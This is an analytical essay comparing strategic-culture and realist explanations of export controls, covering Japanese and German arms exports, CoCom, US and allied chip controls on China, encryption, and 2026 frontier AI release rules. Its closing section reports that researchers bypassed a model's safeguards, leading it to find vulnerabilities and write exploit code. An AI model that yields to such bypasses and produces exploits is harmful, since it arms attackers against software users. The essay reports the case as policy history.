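In 1967 Prime Minister Sato Eisaku told parliament that Japan would not export arms to communist countries, to countries under a United Nations arms embargo, or to countries at war or likely to be. In 1976 Prime Minister Miki Takeo's government extended this restraint to all other countries by declining to promote arms exports to them. The Government of Japan's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) acknowledges that this resulted in a ban on exports to nearly all areas. The constitution did not require the ban. Article 9 renounces war and the means of waging it but, as Samuels (1991) points out in *Reinventing Security*, does not mention making or exporting arms.

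Japan made the first exception in 1983, when it agreed to share military technology with the United States but kept the ban for all other countries. The trade ministry worried that others might ask for the same treatment, especially in the Middle East, where Japan bought its oil. According to Katzenstein and Okawara, the foreign ministry and the Defense Agency answered that Japan could base the exception on its 1954 defence agreement with Washington, since no Middle Eastern country had such an alliance with Japan.

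Prime Minister Abe Shinzo replaced Japan's earlier arms export rules in 2014. The new principles permitted exports that served peace or Japan's own security, but the guidelines limited most finished equipment to five uses: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Japan's New Arms Export Policies* attributes the change to concern about regional security and the declining competitiveness of Japan's defence companies. In December 2023 the government allowed companies to export weapons made under a foreign licence to the country that granted it, so that Japan could send Patriot interceptors to the United States. In 2024 it agreed to let third countries buy the fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy.

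On April 21, 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's cabinet abolished the five categories. Japan may now in principle export any finished weapon, including fighters and submarines, to the 17 countries with which it has transfer agreements, according to the Government of Japan's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026). The list includes the United States, India, the Philippines and Viet Nam. Ministers decide each case and can make an exception for a country at war if Japan's security requires it.

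The rules may soon loosen further. Kommersant's *Kyodo* (2026) relates a November report by the news agency Kyodo that the government might remove a reference to Japan's non-nuclear principles from its arms export document. These principles bar Japan from having or making nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country. A week later, Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) cited an Asahi Shimbun report that the government also planned to promote research aimed at arms exports. The government hopes to finish the changes by the end of the year.

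### Machines and know-how

The ban covered "arms", which Japanese rules define as listed items that armed forces use directly in combat. Chips and carbon fibre that end up in missiles are not on that list. Samuels quotes a foreign ministry report saying that makers of fibre optics and aircraft electronics could build large defence businesses without breaking the embargo. By 1984 a study team of the US Defense Science Board judged Japan equal to or ahead of the United States in sixteen dual-use technologies.

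Samuels attributes this strength to technonationalism, the belief that a nation's security depends as much on its ability to design and make advanced goods as on its weapons. He traces the idea to the 1780s, when the nobleman Hayashi Shihei warned that Japanese gunnery was out of date. Before 1945 the state acted on this belief by building arsenals, whose skills spread to civilian industry. After the war it encouraged Japanese companies to buy foreign know-how and share it with one another. Between 1951 and 1984, they signed more than 40,000 contracts for foreign technology at a total cost of $17 billion. Rival firms did research together, and a company that lost a defence contract often got part of the work as a subcontractor. Engineers could use what they had learned from making tennis rackets or televisions in military products.

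Technonationalism is a lasting belief about security, and it survived the defeat of 1945, which on Berger's account overturned Japan's beliefs about force. But it mostly concerns acquiring technology and spreading it within Japan, and it doesn't clearly predict whether Japan will share technology with foreigners. A technonationalist could sell freely to fund further research, or withhold the technologies Japan was best at. The April 2026 principles mention the need to secure Japan's technological advantage, and Japan had already restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment in 2023.

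The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair showed that Japan's antimilitarism did little to control dual-use goods. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once. The machines could shape large ship propellers very precisely, giving them smoother blades that make less noise. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. Western allies had agreed through a committee called CoCom not to sell such machines to communist countries, so Toshiba Machine described them on its export papers as a simpler model. An employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985.

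The affair became public in 1987. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter, although Soviet designers had begun this work before the machines arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the heads of Toshiba resigned. Japan's trade ministry brought in officials from the Defense Agency and the police to strengthen its controls, and set up a centre to gather intelligence on high-technology trade. Katzenstein and Okawara treat the lapse as an example of the ministry's lack of a military perspective, which resulted from keeping soldiers away from policy.

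Norway had no antimilitarist culture like Japan's, belonged to NATO and shared a border with the Soviet Union, yet a Norwegian company broke the same export rules for the same customer as the Japanese company did. Commercial motives and weak enforcement explain both failures better than either country's culture or strategic position. Japan then tightened its controls because of American anger.

### Lind's test and a reply

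In *Pacifism or Passing the Buck*, Lind (2004) disputes the claim that antimilitarism held Japan back. She argues that Japan had become one of the world's foremost military powers, judging by its total spending and the forces it bought, compared with those of other advanced industrial countries. She attributes the pattern to buck-passing, which means letting an ally carry as much of the burden of defence as it will. In *Japan's Security Evolution*, written after Japan passed new security laws in 2015, Lind argues that Japan has accepted more responsibility over time and that the reforms were one more adjustment, not the end of pacifism. Glosserman (2026), in *Preparation, not pacifism, defines Japan's defense policy*, makes a similar point about the April decision, though he thinks suspicion of the military has been powerful.

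Miyashita (2007) makes the most direct reply to Lind in *Where do norms come from*, accepting that Japan was not weak but arguing that it spent much less on defence than a country of its wealth normally would. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country has an economy of 5,000 and spends 1% of it on defence, while another has an economy of 2,000 and spends 2.5%. Both spend 50, so they are equal military powers by Lind's measure, total spending. Miyashita's measure, spending as a share of the economy, shows that the richer country is holding back. Both measures are reasonable, but only Miyashita's helps show whether something was restraining Japan.

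Miyashita's explanation is closer to Lind's than to Berger's. He argues that the Japanese could hold antimilitarist norms because American protection made them feel safe. In the early 1950s, during the Korean War, more Japanese favoured rearmament than opposed it. More also favoured expanding the armed forces than cutting them in the late 1960s and around 1980, when American commitment to Asia seemed doubtful. The Socialist Party gave up unarmed neutrality when it entered government in the 1990s and moved back towards it in opposition. Berger could answer that norms need time to take root, which would account for weak antimilitarism in 1951, but the later swings in opinion are harder for him to explain.

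Lind's theory of buck-passing explains why a country spends little on its own defence, but not why it refuses to sell weapons, since refusing passes no burden to anyone. Refusing also makes the country's own weapons more expensive, because fewer buyers share the cost of developing them. European governments, which faced the same problem, responded by merging companies, developing weapons jointly and exporting. Moravcsik (1991) reports that France exported between 60% and 90% of the output of its main aircraft systems in the 1960s and 1970s.

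### Germany before and after 2022

West Germany had much the same antimilitarist beliefs as Japan, but it sold weapons to many countries. Its constitution requires federal permission to make or trade in weapons of war, and in 1971 the government adopted principles against sending them to areas of tension. Within these limits, German shipyards sold the Type 209 submarine to more than a dozen foreign navies, though the German navy never used it. West Germany also sold Brazil the nuclear technology described earlier, and German companies helped Libya build a poison gas plant in the 1980s. In 2021 the German government approved more than €9 billion of arms exports, nearly half of them to Egypt.

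German antimilitarism applied mainly to fighting. In January 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Berlin refused to send Ukraine weapons and offered 5,000 helmets. Russia invaded on February 24. Two days later Germany promised 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 anti-aircraft missiles, and the next day Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the German armed forces. Scholz hesitated for months over sending modern battle tanks, and agreed in January 2023 as the United States promised its own. He never agreed to send Taurus cruise missiles.

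This change of policy counts against Berger's forecast, since nobody had attacked a German city and the alliance with the United States was intact. The parties in power included the Greens, who grew partly out of the peace movement, and opposition was mild for so large a change. Berger's defenders can point to the hesitation over tanks and to the rally of many thousands in Berlin in February 2023 against further arms deliveries. Both show that the old beliefs still had supporters, who delayed particular weapons but did not stop the change.

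| Case | Culture predicted | Position predicted | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, weapons, 1976–2013 | Guard | Share with allies | Guarded, then shared technology with the United States from 1983 | For culture |
| Japan, weapons, 2014–2026 | Loosen slowly, against resistance | Share with allies as threats grow | Shared with partners in stages | Both gain something |
| Japan, machine tools, 1980s | No clear forecast | Guard from the Soviet Union | Guarded in law but enforced badly | For neither; commerce and allied pressure |
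| Germany, weapons, before 2022 | Guard | Share with allies, and sell where others would | Sold widely, with limits on areas of tension | For position |
| Germany, weapons for Ukraine, 2022–23 | Refuse, or face strong resistance | Share against Russia | Shared, with delays | For position |

Japan's arms export ban is the clearest case so far of strategic culture predicting policy. Inertia can help explain why the ban lasted until 2014, but not why Japan tightened its rules in 1976, when it could have sold arms to allies.

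### Why Japanese restraint lasted and then ended

Culture may have restrained Japan until threats grew too large. *Japan Steps Up* (Lind, 2022) attributes Tokyo's decision to double defence spending to rising threats in Asia, and the April 2026 principles cite the most severe security environment since 1945. But the threat had also grown in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Soviet forces in the Far East expanded, and Japan responded then with an exception for one ally.

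Another reading is that Japan gave up little by restricting arms exports. Samuels reports that defence production was barely half of one per cent of Japan's industrial output around 1990, so even doubling it through exports would have added little to the total. Most large defence contractors earned their money from other business. The Cipher Brief's *Will Tokyo's Arms Exports Help or Hurt U.S Interests in Asia?* argues that American troops, markets and technology let Japan keep the ban much longer than necessary. Japan later had more to lose from restraint, because modern weapons cost more to develop and partners in joint projects want to export them. Report.az's *Japan opens door to global arms market* notes that American protection also looks less certain under President Trump.

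American protection made it easier for Japan to ban arms exports, but it does not explain why Japan wanted a ban. West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also had American protection, and they all sold arms. The difference came from Japanese politics, most likely from antimilitarism.

Japan's record best fits the view that culture set the pace and wording of change but not its direction. Every major revision since 1983 has loosened the rules, as one would expect of a country with a stronger China next door. The pace depended on who was in government. According to the Government of Japan, talks on abolishing the five categories began after 2022 but reached no conclusion while the Liberal Democrats governed with Komeito, a party with Buddhist roots that was cautious about arms exports. The Liberal Democrats agreed a coalition with a different partner in October 2025, and the categories were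 abolished six months later. China had not become a new threat in those months, though doubts about Washington had grown. Komeito left mainly over political funding, so its departure was not the revolt against arms exports that Berger's test requires. There were street protests, however. Xinhua's *Japan officially eases arms export rules* (2026) shows one outside the prime minister's office on April 16, but Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in publicising such opposition.

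The wording is easier to trace to culture. The April text calls Japan a "peace-loving nation" five times while opening the way to submarine exports, and Takaichi said there was "absolutely no change" in that commitment, according to DW. Governments use such language when they think voters care about it. If the cabinet deletes the reference to nuclear weapons, the wording will also have begun to change with the new policy.

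A record of the talks with Komeito would best separate these readings if it showed whether the party's leaders objected on principle or feared losing votes, and whether they mentioned American protection. Company behavior would also help. Japan sold little after 2014, and CSIS's *Japan's New Defense Export Policy* doubts whether its industry will take the new opportunity. Firms may fear for their reputation at home, which would be a sign of antimilitarism, but The Cipher Brief's *Japan Meets Buyer Resistance in Asian Arms Market* suggests that foreign buyers preferred suppliers with a track record, as when Australia chose French submarines over Japanese ones. Australia's choice of a Japanese frigate design in 2025 suggests that this obstacle was not permanent. The market is the better explanation if Japanese companies now bid and lose, but if they have willing buyers among the 17 countries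 and still don't bid, antimilitarism probably has more influence than the cabinet's decisions suggest.

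## Semiconductors from CoCom to 2026

The processor that trains a chatbot can also simulate a nuclear explosion or find tanks in satellite images. Such semiconductors, or chips, are easier to withhold than most dual-use goods because a few companies dominate several of the steps in making them. Most chip-design software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, whose chip-design businesses all operate mainly from the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon in the most advanced factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

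Washington therefore needs its allies if it wants to keep advanced chips from China. It had the same problem with the Soviet Union.

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the Western committee that controlled exports to communist countries. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), it began work in January 1950 and was not based on a treaty. Decisions had to be unanimous, and the committee couldn't punish anyone. Most arguments were about its industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 270 in 1951, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958.

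American aid is an obvious explanation for the allies' cooperation. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade had risen to $2.5 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist countries, but it never carried out the threat.

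The political scientist Michael Mastanduno gives more weight to fear. In *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), he finds that the State Department opposed coercing the allies and prevailed, and that the Korean War made Europeans more receptive to economic warfare. Some still thought economic warfare too risky, especially Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which Germany had overrun a decade earlier. In 1954 the allies won a large cut in the lists of controlled goods. The United States brought its own list roughly into line with theirs, and the allies agreed to enforce the remaining controls better.

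In *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, Mastanduno (1990) attributes the allies' disagreements to differences in how much they gained from trade with the East, how useful they thought the controls were, and how they saw the relationship between trade and security. The last is close to strategic culture but hard to separate from the first. West Germany, for example, had more to gain from Eastern trade than most allies, and its leaders also believed trade would ease relations with the communist governments.

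A dispute in 1982 showed the limits of American pressure. President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave way in November. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, distrusted the Soviet Union as much as Reagan did, so different beliefs about the enemy don't explain Britain's refusal.

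The United States also asked for many exceptions to the rules it defended. Between 1971 and 1975 it obtained 2,178 of the 4,423 exceptions that CoCom approved, largely because it led the world in computers and so had the most to sell. American companies wanted the sales, although a realist would expect a leader to guard its best technology.

CoCom's controls also leaked, as the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair showed, but they had an advantage that today's controls lack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that the Soviet Union and China had chosen to trade little with the West, whereas China is now thoroughly integrated into the world economy. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no veto over one another's exports, so the United States had to build its chip controls largely outside it.

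### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and the machines that make them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip rule covered only processors that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections.

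BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by relying mainly on a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's H200 chip does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, far above the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of 2,368.

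The diffusion rule of January 2025, issued in President Biden's last week in office, went much further. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and covered the weights of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Eighteen close partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, got nearly unrestricted access, while most other countries faced limits. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia and several foreign governments had objected to it.

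American policy towards China changed repeatedly over the next year and a half. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. By December Trump was willing to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

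In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences to export H200 chips to China with case-by-case review. A seller can ship China at most half as many of a chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so testing brings them through American customs, where they incur a 25% tariff. The arrangement is probably this roundabout because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

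BIS tightened the rules again on November 19, 2026, when it began to require a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance, which is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). The same rule formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass chips on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

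### The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Comparing four states in broadly similar positions is a useful test of the two theories. Each controls a narrow part of the supply chain, depends on American protection and sells a great deal to China.

| State | What it did | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Let ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapse in 2019; restricted its better older machines from September 2023 | Sales of its best machines, though China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024 |
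| Japan | Required licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment from July 2023 | Some advanced sales, though China provided over 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue the following year |
| South Korea | Adopted no matching controls on China and sought American exemptions for its companies' factories there | High-bandwidth memory sales to China, which an American rule stopped in December 2024 |
| Taiwan | Had long limited the technology its companies could use in China; TSMC cut off Huawei in 2020; the government added Huawei to its own control list in 2025 | A customer worth about 14% of TSMC's revenue |

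American pressure explains most of what these states have in common. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their rules less than a year after the American rule of October 2022, following talks among the three governments. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, a claim it enforced less effectively in 1982. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei because of one of these rules. In December 2024 the United States applied a new one to chip-making equipment from South Korea and Taiwan but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had adequate controls of their own. A government that adopted national controls could therefore keep making its own licensing decisions.

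Trade interest helps explain how far each state resisted. South Korea resisted most and had the most to lose, since China and Hong Kong bought more than half its chip exports in 2022 and Samsung and SK Hynix ran large memory factories in China. The Dutch accepted limits on exporting new chipmaking machines, but in 2024 they were reluctant to stop ASML from servicing those already in China. Europeans had treated CoCom's lists much the same way, accepting a core of restrictions and resisting the rest.

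Taiwan, whose territory China claims, did the most on its own initiative. That fits realism, but culture explains it poorly because Taiwan shares a language and much of its strategic literature with China.

An effect of tradition is harder to find in the other three. The Dutch have thought of themselves as a trading nation for centuries, and the Japanese have antimilitarist beliefs, yet the two adopted similar controls within weeks of each other. Tradition may have influenced how Japan presented its rule, which applied to all destinations and didn't name China, much as its arms rules had not named any enemy. But the Dutch rule didn't name China either, and both governments had commercial reasons to be tactful.

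In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Court papers showed that American officials had already told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to be replaced for the company to avoid American restrictions. China blocked exports of chips that Nexperia packaged there, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

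### China's minerals

China is far behind in advanced chips but dominates some of the materials used in chips, magnets and weapons. It produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, most of its germanium and about 90% of its refined rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets.

For decades China mostly sold these minerals cheaply. It did set quotas on rare earth exports, and shipments to Japan stopped in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, but it dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a World Trade Organization case. China was already dominant then, so dominance alone doesn't explain why controls returned in 2023.

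The timing of China's export controls suggests that they respond to American and allied controls. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their lithography rule, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China required export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some car factories were short of magnets. That October it claimed control over some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, a claim closely resembling the American one over foreign goods made with American technology.

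Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October measures for a year. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to the firms they own. The US suspension runs from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

China's conduct supports realism. China guarded the technologies in which it led, and it began to do so when its rival became more hostile, while its strategic culture presumably stayed the same. A proponent of strategic culture could argue that Beijing had been waiting for the right time to act, but that would count as a prediction only if made before 2023.

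### Why Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips

China lags in chips, and its companies would like to buy as many as the United States will sell, but Beijing has held them back. In 2025 officials questioned whether Nvidia's H20 chip was secure and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended that July, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter post *Huawei Executive*.

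Beijing then treated the H200 similarly. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. Officials reportedly wanted companies to train models on Nvidia chips and run them on Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

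Realism can explain why China steers its companies toward domestic chips, because a rival that supplies chips can later cut them off, as Washington did with the H20. Guaranteed demand at home also helps Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, improve. But the Chinese Communist Party has praised self-reliance since Mao's time, and a cultural theorist could have predicted the same policy. The best evidence against the cultural explanation is that Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips freely until the American controls of 2022, even though self-reliance was already an official ideal.

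The policy is expensive. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Chinese buyers also smuggle chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

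China also keeps most of its own AI chips at home, though mainly because it has too few. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei postponed foreign sales for that reason. A historian who saw only the lack of exports might wrongly score this as guarding. China's October 2026 draft controls, which include some chip-design technology, are better evidence that it intends to guard.

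### China's remaining compute gap

Realists need to know how far China lags in compute, the computing power available for AI. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

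They concluded that the Horinger site had the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of roughly 3% to 12% if we treat the Colossus figure as exact. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

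This comparison covers only two sites, and China could have more medium-sized ones. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China against 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap. But those totals include ordinary data centres, and power capacity doesn't measure how good the chips are. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

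Memory is a large part of Huawei's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. South Korea's memory companies therefore matter to the American controls almost as much as ASML does.

American chips could add substantially to China's AI computing power. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100, so the 600,000 held in Hong Kong have more than seven times Horinger's processing performance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would supply an amount of AI computing power that China's own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029.

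### Reversals without a change in the rival

Realism predicted the controls of 2022 and 2023, since the United States had a large lead over China, its main rival, which could not get equivalent chips elsewhere. Those conditions still held when the United States decided to sell the H200, so realism did not predict that decision. The loss from release (L in the earlier formula) had if anything risen, because AI had become more useful to armed forces. The chance that China would get such chips anyway (A) was still low, because Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200.

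The gain from release (G) had changed slightly, because the government now took a share. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-class chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The 25% tariff would bring in about $600 million, or roughly 0.03% of federal spending in a quarter. That sum is too small to justify strengthening a rival's military, so if money drove the decision, it was mostly Nvidia's money.

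One realist reply is that selling older chips might keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia's software and take customers from Huawei. Huang and some officials made this argument, and Beijing's reluctance to buy suggests that it took the risk of dependence seriously. But the argument was equally strong in April 2025, when the administration stopped H20 sales to China.

The better reply is that China had found a way to hurt the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of the talks over rare earth magnets. A state that gives up something valuable to regain a vital supply acts as realists expect. Realism therefore explains the H20 decision fairly well, but it explains the H200 decision less well because the rare earth truce was more than five weeks old when Trump approved those sales.

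The H200 decision looks more like a result of domestic politics. It followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. A realist could still point out that the newest chips stayed off limits throughout. Morrison Foerster describes controls as expanding since 2022, though unevenly, so a realist who forecast only that trend would have been largely right.

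| Case | Culture predicted | Position predicted | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom allies, 1950–1994 | Different policies | Guard from the Soviet bloc | Guarded a core list and resisted a longer one | For position, with trade interest setting the limits |
| United States, chips, 2022–24 | No clear forecast | Guard | Guarded | For position, but an easy test |
| United States, H20 and H200, 2025–26 | Much the same treatment throughout | Guard | Blocked the H20, then licensed both for a share of the revenue | Against both, though rare earths partly explain the H20 |
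| Four allies, 2019–2025 | Different policies | Guard from China | Restricted sales to different degrees | For neither clearly; American pressure and trade interest, plus threat for Taiwan |
| China, minerals, 2015–2025 | Much the same treatment throughout | Guard when a rival turns hostile | Released, then guarded | For position |
| China, Nvidia chips, 2022–26 | Self-reliance | Avoid depending on a rival | Limited purchases | Slightly for position, because of the timing |

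The November 2026 rule is also hard to attribute to China's position. Commerce issued it days after Huang resigned over reports about his personal conduct, including an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of passing chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Evidence of leaks would be a good realist reason to tighten the rules, but officials had known about smuggling for years.

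*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, also says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules so openly. The disclaimer suggests that other parts of the government had taken over a policy that Commerce had been loosening, while the threat from China and Americans' beliefs stayed much the same.

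## Frontier AI release in the United States

The United States had tried to control exports of software before. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed the same kind of licence as arms dealers. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted foreigners to use codes it could break.

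In practice, companies could easily export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying values, mostly on ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so cracking the 128-bit keys that American customers could use would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

U.S. export controls on encryption software did not apply to printed books. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned printed PGP code back into a working program.

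Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed. The full court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 a second appeals court also treated source code as speech.

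By then, foreign companies were also selling strong encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software companies complained of lost sales, and many members of Congress supported a bill to relax the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption exports from the State Department, let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers. Programmers could post free source code online if they notified the government.

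Foreign availability explains the timing of this change fairly well, although President Clinton had asserted in his 1996 order on encryption that exports could do harm even where foreigners sold comparable products. The government guarded encryption for decades despite the American belief in free speech, but that belief gave Bernstein grounds to sue. Belief in free speech is not a belief about force, so it is strategic culture only in a loose sense. Still, free speech and free markets are the American traditions that would lead someone to predict openness about AI.

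### From promotion to review

The January 2025 diffusion rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, arguing that it would have stifled innovation. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), issued the same month, made it policy to have American AI adopted worldwide.

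The reason given in the order was mostly realist, although the policy looks like faith in markets. Wide adoption was meant to strengthen ties with allies and secure American "technological dominance". A leading country that sells access to its models but keeps the weights can also cut customers off later, much as a reactor supplier can withhold fuel.

The administration grew more cautious in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. The White House objected when Anthropic then wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

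On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before even a limited release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

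The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. This disclaimer applies only to that section, so it did not change the Commerce Department's separate powers over exports.

The voluntary design has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also says that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two administrations with very different views on regulation adopted some similar measures, which suggests that the technology mattered more than the party in power.

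### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

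The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 barred even the foreigners on Anthropic's own staff from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut them off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in its briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that an American company could unknowingly violate such an order if a foreign employee used sales software that sent requests to Fable 5 in the background.

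The June 26 exemption let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The controls ended four days later.

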